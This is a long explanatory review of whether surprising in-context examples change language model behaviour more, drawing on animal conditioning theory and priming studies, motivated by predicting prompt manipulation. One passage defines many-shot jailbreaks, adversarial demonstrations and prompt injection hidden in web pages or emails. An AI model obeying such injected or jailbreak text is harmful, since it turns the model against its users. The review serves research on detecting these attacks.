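# Do surprising in-context examples change a language model's behaviour more, and does this predict manipulation?

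## In-context learning, surprise and conditioning

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training sets its internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Its behaviour still varies with the prompt, because each prediction depends on the text before it. In-context learning is this adaptation to material in the prompt without any change to the weights. For example, if a prompt consists of the word pairs "hot – cold" and "tall – short", followed by "early –", a capable model will almost certainly continue with "late". Given only "early –", it might well write "morning". Each pair is a demonstration, which is an example in the prompt that shows a behaviour, or an input with its answer.

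Some demonstrations change a model's behaviour more than others, and it isn't obvious why. One possible explanation comes from the psychology of animal learning, where an influential line of theory holds that animals learn about an event to the extent that it surprises them. Research on structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just met, gives some reason to try this idea on language models. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) treats priming in a model as a simple form of in-context learning, with the earlier sentence as the demonstration. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports that less expected sentences prime models more strongly, a pattern known as the inverse frequency effect.

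People who want a model to misbehave often manipulate it through text in its prompt. If more surprising text changes a model's behaviour more, we might be able to use surprise to predict which attacks will work, and perhaps to help catch them.

### Surprise in numbers

"Surprise" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse. The word pairs above can show the differences, using round numbers and base-2 logarithms. Suppose the model's context is only "hot –" and it gives "cold" a probability of 0.25.

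The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand. "Cold" has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would have 10 bits.

Prediction error is the signed difference between what occurred and what the learner expected. If a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.25 and "cold" appears, the error is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If another word appears, the error for "cold" is −0.25. Surprisal is never negative, so it doesn't indicate direction, and it grows without limit as the probability of the word that appeared shrinks.

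The prior is the model's tendency before it reads the examples. Suppose the model initially treats "this is a list of opposites" as 20% likely and "this is a list of common phrases" as 80% likely. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior log-odds of "this is a list of opposites" are therefore log₂(0.2/0.8), or −2. Even chances correspond to log-odds of zero.

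A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an example is under one hypothesis than under another. If "cold" is certain to follow "hot" in a list of opposites but has a 1 in 16 chance of following it in a list of phrases (where "dog" or "water" could also follow), the ratio is 16. Reading "cold" then multiplies the odds that the list is one of opposites by 16, for example from 1:4 to 4:1, which raises the base-2 log-odds from −2 to +2.

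A high surprisal does not guarantee a high likelihood ratio. A random misspelling after "hot" would be far more surprising than "cold", but if it were equally improbable in both kinds of list, the ratio would be 1 and the reader would learn nothing about the list. Psychologists also use "surprise" to mean different things. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) sorted 18 mathematical definitions into four groups by what they measure: the mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, surprise that takes the learner's confidence into account, and the amount by which a belief moves. In their example, a person who opens the curtains on fresh snow after a forecast of sun may be surprised because the expectation was wrong, or because the forecast now deserves less trust. If surprise is the size of the update,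 then "surprising examples change behaviour more" is close to true by definition. The claim is testable only if surprise is something that can be measured before the change, such as surprisal.

### Three meanings of "moves behaviour more"

An example's effect on behaviour also needs to be measured carefully. The most direct measure is the change in the probability of some behaviour. If one demonstration raises the probability of a behaviour from 0.50 to 0.60, and another raises the probability of a different behaviour from 0.01 to 0.05, the first has the larger effect by this measure, because it adds ten percentage points and the second adds four.

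The order reverses in log-odds, where the step from 0.50 to 0.60 is about 0.6 bits and the step from 0.01 to 0.05 is about 2.4. The better scale depends on the question. Probability shows how often a model will misbehave, but log-odds is usually better for measuring how hard an example pushes, because the same push changes a probability less when it is near zero or one. For example, a push of 2 bits raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.80, but raises one of 0.01 only to about 0.04. An experimenter who reports only one scale can therefore find an effect of surprise, or miss one, because of the scale they chose.

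How far a change in behaviour spreads to other tasks is separate from either scale. The word pairs make the model answer the next pair with an opposite, but they may or may not change how it writes a recipe later in the same conversation. An example might have a large effect on the task it demonstrates and none elsewhere, or a modest effect on everything. This matters a lot for manipulation because a demonstration that affects only near-copies of itself is much less dangerous than one that makes the model less restrained in general. The idea of prediction error gives no way to work out how far a change will spread.

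### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In Pavlovian conditioning an experimenter presents a neutral cue, such as a tone, just before an event that matters to the animal, such as food or a mild shock. After some repetitions the animal responds to the cue. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, name the theory that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 as the most influential account of what happens in between. It gives each cue an associative strength, V, which changes on every trial by

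ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero when no outcome follows. ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, or the animal's prediction. The prediction error is λ − ΣV. The constants α and β depend on how noticeable the cue is and on the properties of the outcome, and their product is the learning rate.

Suppose a tone always precedes a shock, λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. The tone's strength starts at zero, so the error on the first trial is 1 and the strength rises by 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, so the strength rises by 0.21 to 0.51. On the third the error is 0.49, so the strength rises by 0.147 to 0.657. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so the strength after n pairings is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which reaches 0.997 by the sixteenth. *Beyond Rescorla-Wagner* (Calcagni, Harris and Pellón, 2020) uses this closed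 formula for the learning curve.

If a light is now added to the tone and the shock stays the same, the light gains only about 0.001 on its first trial, because the rule sums over all the cues present and the error is already down to 0.003. The light will never gain much more. If the animal had met the light and the tone together from the start, the two cues would have shared the error, and each would have a strength of about 0.50 after eight trials. Older theories compared the outcome with each cue's own strength. Under those theories, the light would gain 0.30 on its first trial whatever the animal had already learned about the tone.

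The Rescorla-Wagner model is one form of the delta rule, a family of learning rules in which the change on each trial is proportional to the prediction error. The engineers' version, the Widrow-Hoff rule, is used in artificial neural networks, and equivalence to Rescorla-Wagner had become a benchmark for such networks by the time of the review *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) traces the model's influence in verbal learning, social psychology and human categorisation. Applying it to a prompt is a further extension of this kind, but no weights change in a prompt, so anything like V would have to exist in the language model's temporary activity.

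### Kamin's blocking experiment

The failure of the added cue is called blocking. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes the experiment, which came before the equation. Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then presented a noise or a light for three minutes before a half-second shock. A rat that has learned to fear the cue stops pressing while the cue lasts. Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue had no effect, and .00 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. Every group ended with a test of the light alone.

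| First phase | Second phase | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 trials of light and noise | .05 |
| 16 trials of noise | 8 trials of light and noise | .45 |
| 24 trials of noise | none | .44 |
| 16 trials of noise | 8 trials of light and noise, with a stronger shock | .14 |
| 8 trials of noise, with the stronger shock | 8 trials of light and noise, with the stronger shock | .36 |

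Rats that were exposed to the light and the noise together from the start feared the light. Rats that had already learned that the noise predicted a shock behaved as if the light had never preceded one, although it had done so eight times. When the light was introduced along with a stronger shock, the noise no longer predicted the full outcome, and the rats learned about the light. When the shock had been strong from the beginning, most of the blocking came back, so the strength of the shock alone cannot explain the learning.

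Kamin's rats noticed the light the first time it appeared with the noise. Among 153 rats that had already had 16 noise trials, the median ratio rose from .02 to .15 when the light was added, before the shock on that trial could have taught them anything. This ruled out, at least on that trial, Kamin's initial suspicion that the noise held the rats' attention and they missed the light. Kamin proposed instead that an outcome produces learning only if it sets off some "mental work" in the animal, which happens only when the outcome is surprising. Rescorla and Wagner turned part of that idea into their equation. The equation also fits Kamin's finding that rats whose training with the first cue stopped early showed only partial blocking, as one would expect if some prediction error remained when the second cue was added.

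Other findings fit the equation less well. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, describe an experiment by Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton in which rats had learned that a light predicts one shock. The experimenters then added a tone and, for some of the rats, gave an unexpected second shock ten seconds after the first. The extra shock did not increase learning about the tone on the trial where it occurred, but it did on the next trial. This suggests that surprise can work by making an animal readier to learn from what follows, rather than by giving the surprising event itself more weight.

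### Latent inhibition

Animals are slower to learn what a cue predicts if they have already met it many times without consequence. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not produce this effect, which is called latent inhibition. Lubow and Moore reported it in 1959 in goats and sheep, using a light and a moving rotor blade as cues. *A Developmental Trajectory of Latent Inhibition* (Mah and Haselgrove, 2024) describes the procedure. Each animal first met one of the cues ten times with no consequence. Then both cues, on separate trials, preceded a mild shock to the foreleg, and the experimenters recorded whether the animal flexed its leg when the cue appeared. The animals took 26 trials to reach the criterion with the familiar cue and 19 with the new one, according to *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018).

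For the ten exposures, λ in the equation is 0 because no outcome follows, and V is 0 because the cue is new. The error is therefore 0 − 0, and the cue's strength doesn't change however often it is repeated. Under this rule, the familiar cue is no different from a new one when the shocks begin. Wagner and Rescorla saw this problem and allowed that exposure might lower α, the cue's own contribution to the learning rate. But as Pearce and Hall point out, they gave no rule for how α falls and made no use of the change elsewhere.

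Latent inhibition therefore needs a second idea, that attention to a cue changes with experience. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that attention to a cue, α, rises if the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present and falls if it does no better than they do. During the exposures, the cue is no better than its surroundings at predicting that nothing will follow, so attention to it declines. The theory also explains blocking without summing the cues' predictions. The rat learns a little about the added light on its first trial, finds it a poorer predictor than the noise, and stops attending to it.

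Pearce and Hall proposed nearly the reverse. An animal has no need to study a cue whose consequences it already knows, so in their theory attention to a cue equals the absolute prediction error on the previous trial. If nothing is predicted and nothing happens, a single exposure to the cue reduces attention to zero, which is too quick. The later version, which Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) put into simulation software in *PALMS*, takes a weighted average of the latest error and the previous level of attention. If the latest error has a weight of 0.2, ten such exposures reduce attention from 1 to about 0.11, and later learning about the cue starts slowly.

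The two theories disagree about how quickly animals learn something new about a cue that already predicts well. Hall and Pearce paired a tone with a weak shock 60 times and then made the shock stronger. Mackintosh's rule implies fast learning, because the tone had been the best predictor. The rats learned more slowly than rats for which the tone was new. Presenting the tone twice without a shock just before the change removed this disadvantage, as the Pearce-Hall rule predicts. Yet animals that have learned to choose by colour pick up a new colour rule faster than a new rule about the orientation of lines, which favours Mackintosh. Pearce and Bouton concluded that more than one mechanism is probably at work, and about 25 years later Fixman and colleagues still find evidence on both sides.

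Byrom and colleagues review explanations other than attention. In some, the animal learns the new association perfectly well, but the older memory that the cue means nothing interferes with retrieving it. Another possible explanation is purely statistical: a learner that pools both phases of the experiment has often seen the cue followed by nothing, so a slow response would fairly reflect all its evidence. In their example, 80 exposures reduce the overall contingency between cue and outcome from 1 to 0.2.

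Researchers disagree about how reliably people show latent inhibition. Of the 59 studies of adults that Byrom and colleagues reviewed, 52 found some slowing, but the reviewers judged that none had the controls to attribute it to mere exposure. Most human experiments keep participants busy with another task while the cue appears, and people may learn during that task that the cue is irrelevant, or learn not to respond to it. The review *Latent Inhibition in Schizophrenia and Schizotypy* is more favourable and cites replications across several senses. Mah and Haselgrove tried to address part of the objection by having participants read every letter aloud, including the pre-exposed one, so that it was never irrelevant. In 175 children aged 4 to 14, the effect grew with age and became significant at about 6.7 years, whereas earlier studies had found that it faded in older children. Any comparison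 between language models and human latent inhibition therefore relies on rather uncertain human results, although the evidence from animals is much firmer.

### Manipulation through the prompt, and four views of it

Three kinds of attempts to manipulate a model through its prompt, among others, are relevant here. A many-shot jailbreak is a long series of demonstrations of compliance, meant to weaken a model's refusals. An adversarial demonstration is an in-context example chosen or altered to make the model's later answers wrong or harmful. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model was only supposed to read, such as a web page or an email.

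Four views of what gives an example its influence lead to different predictions about these attacks. On the error-driven view, a model adapts to its prompt much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule adapts to trials, and an example's influence is proportional to the prediction error it causes. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains why this kind of updating implies the inverse frequency effect. On the evidence-weighing view, the model acts as if it were choosing between hypotheses about the text, so an example's influence depends on the likelihood ratio, and a surprising example that fits every hypothesis equally badly should have no effect. On the retrieval view, influence comes from softmax attention, the standard mechanism in transformers (the design behind most current language models), which keeps past tokens and retrieves them by similarity. An example's resemblance to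 the present question should then matter a good deal and its surprisal very little. On the discounting view, surprise should reduce an example's influence, because a model may treat text that fits badly with everything else it has read as noise and give it less weight.

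## The view that models learn from prediction error

Language models learn from prediction error during training. This is the best reason to suspect that they do something similar when they process a prompt after training, even though their weights no longer change. The training rule also makes this view precise enough to test.

### The error signal in training

During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of the model's error is cross-entropy, which for a single token is its surprisal. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the cross-entropy, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy.

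In its last step, the model gives each token a score. A token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 5%, and 0.10 if it gave 90%. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability, so the most probable wrong token's score falls the most. The quantity 1 − p is the Rescorla-Wagner error with λ set to 1 and the model's probability in place of the animal's summed prediction.

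The push can't exceed 1, however high the surprisal. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, and one with a probability of 0.05% has 11 bits, yet the push grows only from 0.95 to 0.9995. A model that learned from its prompt in this way should therefore respond much more to an unexpected example than to an expected one, but making the example even more unexpected should add little. The effect should be clearest in log-odds, because that is the scale on which scores act.

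### Transformers that imitate gradient descent

Several groups have shown that a transformer can, in principle, carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt during a single forward pass, the calculations that lead from the prompt to a prediction. The best-known construction, by von Oswald and colleagues (2023), uses problems much simpler than language. Suppose the prompt contains the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the partner of 3. Ordinary gradient descent could fit the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0. Each step multiplies every example's error by its x, adds up the results, and increases w by that sum times the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. The errors on the two examples are now 1 and 2, so the second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. The third step raises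 the prediction to 5.25, and further steps bring it closer to 6.

An attention layer can produce the same predictions without storing w. Attention compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up what the earlier tokens carry, weighted by how well they match. Suppose each example carries its error, and the match is the example's x multiplied by the question's x. The layer then outputs 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3), which is 3 again. If it also reduces the examples' errors to 1 and 2, the next layer adds 1.5 and reaches 4.5, so each layer performs one step of learning. An example that the earlier layers already predict has an error of zero and contributes nothing, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

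This construction leaves out the softmax, which standard attention uses to convert the matches into weights that add up to one. Some newer designs build a delta rule into the attention layer. Other researchers trained transformers on regression problems of this kind and found that the models learned to solve new ones from the prompt. Dai and colleagues (2023) pointed out that attention and gradient descent are algebraically similar, and described in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning (further training on new examples).

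Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that these results have little to do with actual language models. In the constructions, researchers choose the weights by hand or train the network specifically to learn from its context, whereas language models are trained only to predict natural text and in-context learning emerges as a by-product. When Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real models, they found inconsistencies and left open whether the two are equivalent. The mathematics therefore shows that a forward pass could compute a prediction error, but researchers have to test models trained on ordinary text to find out whether it does.

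### The inverse frequency effect in seven models

*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) uses a test from research on structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just met. English speakers can describe a transfer with the double-object form ("A girl bought a guy a coffee") or the prepositional form ("A girl bought a coffee for a guy"). One theory of priming holds that the structure stays active in memory for a while, so it shouldn't matter whether the first sentence was surprising. Another holds that people adjust their expectations in proportion to their errors. This theory predicts the inverse frequency effect, in which less expected structures prime more strongly. For example, "give" occurs more often in the double-object form, so a prepositional sentence with "give" should prime more strongly than a double-object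 one.

The researchers used 22 verbs to build 92,400 pairs of sentences, each with a first sentence (the prime) and a second (the target) that had no words in common. For each model, they measured a verb's bias as the probability the model gave to the prepositional version of the verb's sentences, as a share of the total it gave to both versions. They then measured the same share for the target sentences after a prime and plotted it against the bias of the prime's verb.

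If more surprising primes have stronger effects, the prepositional share should fall as the prime verb's prepositional bias rises, so the fitted line should slope downwards for both kinds of prime. A prepositional prime becomes less surprising as this bias rises, so it should raise the prepositional share less. A double-object prime becomes more surprising, so it should lower the share more.

As a check, Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned the smallest model, GPT-2 small, on one prime at a time. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which learns from prediction error, so the effect should appear. Both slopes were negative, but only the one for double-object primes was clearly below zero. The test can therefore fail to show a clear effect for one of the two prime types even when a model is certainly learning from prediction error.

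Then they put the prime in the prompt, without updating the weights. The table gives the slopes for the original sentences and for a second set in which a pronoun replaced the recipient ("bought him a coffee"). An asterisk marks a slope with a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Pronoun, prepositional prime | Pronoun, double-object prime | No pronoun, prepositional prime | No pronoun, double-object prime |
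|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.035 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* | −0.026 | −0.111 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.012 | −0.095* | −0.013 | −0.102 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* | −0.066 | −0.177* |
| davinci-002 | −0.078* | −0.078* | −0.064 | −0.145* |

GPT-2 shows no reliable effect at any size. In the four larger models, all 16 slopes are negative and eight are statistically significant. In GPT-2 small, the same sentences produced the effect when the model trained on them but not when it only read them.

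The effect of surprise is modest where it does appear. In davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, the fitted lines for the share of the prepositional form in the pronoun sentences start at 0.403 after a prepositional prime and 0.223 after a double-object prime, a difference of 0.18. Going from a verb that never takes the prepositional form to one that always does would change the share by only 0.078, and real verbs are closer together than that. So the model mainly copies the structure it has just read, and surprise adjusts how strongly it does so. The effect of surprise is somewhat larger relative to that of the prime on the log-odds scale, where the change of 0.078 amounts to roughly 0.5 bits after a prepositional prime and 0.8 bits after a double-object prime, compared with about 1.2 bits for the choice of prime.

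For the sentences without pronouns, every confidence interval in the paper includes zero. In davinci-002, the interval for the slope for double-object primes runs from −0.301 to 0.012. The paper labels its intervals as 95%, but they are as wide as 99% intervals should be, given the standard errors in its appendix. A true 95% interval for that slope would run from about −0.26 to −0.03, which agrees with the p-value of 0.016. The slopes without pronouns are also less precise, with standard errors in davinci-002 two to four times as large as those with pronouns, so they are weak evidence that the effect is absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models behave more like error-driven learners on sentences with pronouns because these are more common in their training data.

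They also conclude that the effect grows with model size. This is plausible, but the seven models come from three families that differ in much more than size. Within the Llama 2 family, the slopes are steeper for the 13B model than for the 7B model, but with pronouns neither difference is large compared with its standard error. The researchers predicted a stronger effect in GPT-4 but could not test this because they lacked access to the model's probabilities. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than the models people use in 2026.

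### What else predicts priming

The earlier *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* measured surprise more directly. It calculated the surprisal of each whole prime and entered it into a regression with other possible influences, using 30,000 pairs of sentences. The models were GPT-2 large and several with about 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The inverse frequency effect appeared for both structures. Priming by one structure was also stronger when the verb preferred the other, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues later looked for.

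Shared words predicted priming better than surprisal did. Priming was much stronger when the two sentences shared a verb, a preposition or even articles. People don't show this sensitivity to prepositions in sentences of this kind, so the models were probably relying more on surface cues than people do. All the predictors together explained 25.7% of the variance in priming for the prepositional form and 22.7% for the double-object form. Surprisal accounts for only part of that, and about three quarters of the variance remains unexplained.

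The effect may help explain why the double-object form primed the models more strongly than the prepositional form did, when people usually show the reverse. Most of the verbs in the study were biased towards the prepositional form in the models, so most double-object primes were in the less expected form. If so, models and people might follow a similar rule but start from different expectations.

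The study also raises a difficulty for inferring mechanism from behaviour. If people repeat surprising structures more often, the text they write contains that regularity. A model that learns to predict human text could reproduce the regularity without calculating an error, just as it could learn that rude emails often get rude replies. The researchers propose to test this by training models on text whose statistics they control. If the effect appeared in a model whose training text did not contain it, that would be much stronger evidence for an error signal. A reader who weighs hypotheses about the text would also respond more to unexpected sentences, so the inverse frequency effect alone cannot establish the error-driven view.

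### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from 2026 use more recent models, though neither repeats the test with verb biases. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, by having them complete sentences in their own words, whereas earlier work had mostly measured the probability of sentences that the experimenters supplied. At baseline, the models produced the prepositional form more often than the double-object form. Priming increased the double-object form more in relative terms and the prepositional form more in absolute terms.

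Whether this counts as an inverse frequency effect depends on the scale, because a rare structure can gain fewer percentage points than a common one and still gain more in log-odds. Pucci and colleagues consider the relative increase consistent with an inverse frequency effect, and suggest that the models' general preference for the prepositional form partly hides the effect. They did not test whether a more surprising prime had a larger effect on the same structure, so their result is only indirect support.

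*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) provides a closer test in 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It uses garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a mistaken analysis. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. The prediction error therefore occurs at a known word, "ran". A comma after "hunted" would prevent the mistake, so Ding measured the error as the surprisal of "ran" without the comma minus its surprisal with the comma.

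A reader that learns from prediction error should learn from this sentence that a noun in that position may start a new clause, and should be less surprised when another sentence does the same. The models adapted in this direction on the main set of sentences, and larger prediction errors went with more adaptation in 21 of 22 models. On new sentences, this relationship held in only 9 of 15 models. It also held in 6 of 9 models for a second type of garden path, but did not appear for a third type.

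Sentences that cause larger errors may differ in other ways, so Ding also kept the beginning of each sentence fixed and varied only how it continued. More surprising continuations produced more adaptation in the three models that had shown the relationship before, and made no difference in two that had not. The error at the word that ruled out the first analysis predicted adaptation much better than the surprisal of the whole continuation, which predicted little. This is some of the best evidence for the error-driven view, because the experiment changed the error while keeping the mistaken analysis the same. It also suggests that a single surprisal score for a whole text can miss the surprise that predicts adaptation.

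The same sentences had a second effect that prediction error doesn't explain. After reading about the deer, the models became more likely to treat the noun in a new sentence as an object, even though that analysis had just turned out to be wrong. The effect averaged 0.72 nats of log-odds (about 1 bit), roughly three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was an object. It was larger when the model had expected an object more strongly. A learner that corrected its expectations in proportion to its errors would have become less likely to expect an object.

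To locate the two effects, Ding replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from the version with the comma. Replacing the activity at "the deer" removed almost all of the leftover effect in the two largest models in this test. Replacing the activity at the later words did not remove the leftover effect, but the adaptation came from those words. A transformer keeps what it computed at each token, so the original analysis of "the deer" remains available after "ran" contradicts it. Both theories of priming seem to describe something real in these models. The leftover analysis had the stronger effect on which structure the model would produce next, and the error-driven adaptation showed up mainly in the model's surprisal at the next garden path.

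Similarly, a statement still affects the models' predictions after a plain correction. When a text said that a meeting was on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday, eight of nine models still assigned Thursday more probability, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats, than when the text mentioned Thursday in connection with some other event. A delta rule would at least partly overwrite the old value, whereas these models keep and use both statements.

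### An error signal that goes unused

If models learn in context from prediction error, we should be able to find that error inside them. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, by the same three researchers who ran the test with 22 verbs, looks for it in Llama 2 13B and two Llama 3 models. The researchers gave a model several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded its internal activity at the verb of the last one. They averaged this activity over ten such sequences to get a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the model's activity later to imitate the effect of reading the sentences.

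Vectors from the middle layers onwards caused priming. Adding one from prepositional sentences made the model favour the prepositional form in a new sentence, and adding one from double-object sentences made it favour the double-object form. But the inverse frequency effect was missing, and the slopes were positive where they should have been negative. A verb with a strong prepositional bias pushed the next sentence further towards the prepositional form, as if the verb's usual preference and the structure of the prime added together.

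The researchers then looked for the error directly. They defined it as the verb's prepositional bias minus 1 for a prepositional prime, and minus 0 for a double-object prime. They found a direction in the vectors that tracked this error, and changing a vector along that direction shifted the model's preferences by graded amounts, as expected from an error-driven update. So the vectors contain something like an error signal, but adding them to the model does not by itself make the model use it.

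This might mean that learning from a prompt involves more than a shift in the model's state. The researchers suggest that the context may act more like a small temporary change to the model's calculations, which a single added vector can't reproduce. But the method could also have missed the effect. It recorded activity only at the verb, a few words before the sentence's structure becomes clear. Each vector also came from a run of sentences with the same verb and structure, so the combination may no longer have been very surprising by the last one. And the error measure depends heavily on the prime's structure, so changing the measure partly means changing the structure.

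### Surprising labels and rewards

Most demonstrations used in practice resemble worked exercises, such as a film review with the label "positive", more than priming sentences. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured the surprisal of each demonstration's label, given the input and the demonstrations before it. They then added one new demonstration to a fixed prompt and recorded how much it shifted the model's general tendency to answer with one label or the other.

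On four tasks with two possible labels, more surprising labels were correlated with larger shifts towards those labels. The correlation was clearest among demonstrations with the same label. It was less stable when the researchers pooled both labels, because the models also tended to move away from whichever label they had seen most recently. This tendency faded with more demonstrations. Tan and colleagues interpret the correlation as Bayesian updating, so the same data can fit two of the four views.

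The researchers also used the surprise values to correct the models' biases. A small additional network took the sequence of surprises as input and adjusted the final probabilities. With three demonstrations, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. But most of the benefit may have come from the direction of each surprise. When the researchers kept the directions and discarded the sizes, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on sentiment, paraphrase and question-answering tasks, and rose by 0.7 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

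The sign of a prediction error can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert and colleagues (2024) had language models make repeated choices and see the outcomes in the prompt. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from those that were worse. The asymmetry reversed for outcomes of options the model had not chosen, and disappeared when the task did not present the outcomes as results of the model's own choices. A delta rule can describe this if it has separate learning rates for positive and negative errors, but the rates would have to depend on how the prompt frames the task, so two equally surprising examples could have quite different effects.

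### Training on a surprising fact and reading one

The clearest evidence that surprise predicts how far a change will spread comes from changes to a model's weights. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. The texts ranged from plain facts to fantastical stories and scrambled words, and each contained one of 12 keywords. After training on a text that connected joy with the colour vermilion, a model also became more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The researchers measured this spread by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme.

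Of eight properties of the texts measured before training, the keyword's probability in its context best predicted how much it would spread. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread, while those with a higher probability spread very little. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. In one experiment with PaLM 2, three exposures to a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the relationship.

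Sun and colleagues say they still do not know why a surprising text spreads further. One possible explanation is that the model has to change more to learn it, since raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 takes a bigger adjustment than raising it from 0.1. In PaLM 2, memorising a text and spreading its keyword did increase together over the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma they did not.

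They then put the same 1,320 texts in the prompt without changing the weights. The relationship between the keyword's probability and its spread was "much diminished", though still somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". The weaker relationship matters for manipulation because most attackers can only change the prompt. The researchers presented the texts in only one way, telling the model that the strange story was true and that strange consequences followed from it, which could itself have affected how far the keyword spread. Still, the experiment is the most direct comparison between training on a text and reading it in the prompt.

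The researchers tested two remedies for the unwanted spread in training. The first rewrites a text so that related ideas lead up to the surprising keyword, which makes the keyword much less surprising. For a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion, for example, the new version first describes the colour as a bright red-orange. For the 48 texts that had spread the most, the rewriting reduced spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The result also supports a causal role for surprise, because the rewriting kept the claim but made the keyword more probable, although it changed the text's wording and length too.

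The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeps the rest. Sun and colleagues found it by accident. They had expected the largest changes to be the useful ones, but discarding them cut spread in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, left memory for the text mostly intact, and did not harm the model's ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text. This remedy has no direct equivalent for a prompt, which doesn't change the weights. Rewriting a text to make it less surprising could work in a prompt in principle, but it may not achieve much if surprise has little influence on how far the text spreads there.

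## The view that models weigh evidence between hypotheses

On the evidence-weighing view, a language model uses the examples in its prompt as evidence about which task, speaker or source produced the text, and predicts what that source would write next. Similarly, someone who opens a book in the middle and finds a recipe will expect another recipe on the next page. A model can respond to surprising text in this way without correcting any errors. The ideal form of this reasoning is Bayesian inference, which uses a rule of probability to update prior beliefs with new evidence.

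### The prompt as evidence about its source

This view of in-context learning goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In their account, every training document has a hidden concept that governs how it continues. Biographies, for example, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict a document's later sentences, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. If a prompt lists several people with their nationalities and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer in the same way that a nationality should follow.

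The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. After n examples, the likelihood ratio between a wrong concept and the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. If the examples provide an average of 1 bit of evidence each for the right concept, ten examples multiply the odds in its favour by 1,024.

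Prompts of this kind don't read like ordinary text. After "German", a biography would normally go on to an occupation, so a jump to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still finds the right concept if the examples' evidence for it outweighs the error these unnatural joins introduce. The joins are surprising, but they need not favour one concept over another.

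The researchers also trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on artificial text with hidden concepts. Both types learned from examples in the prompt, an ability that depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. The proof covers only training text with a particular statistical structure, and it assumes that the demonstrated task is among the concepts the model has learned. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

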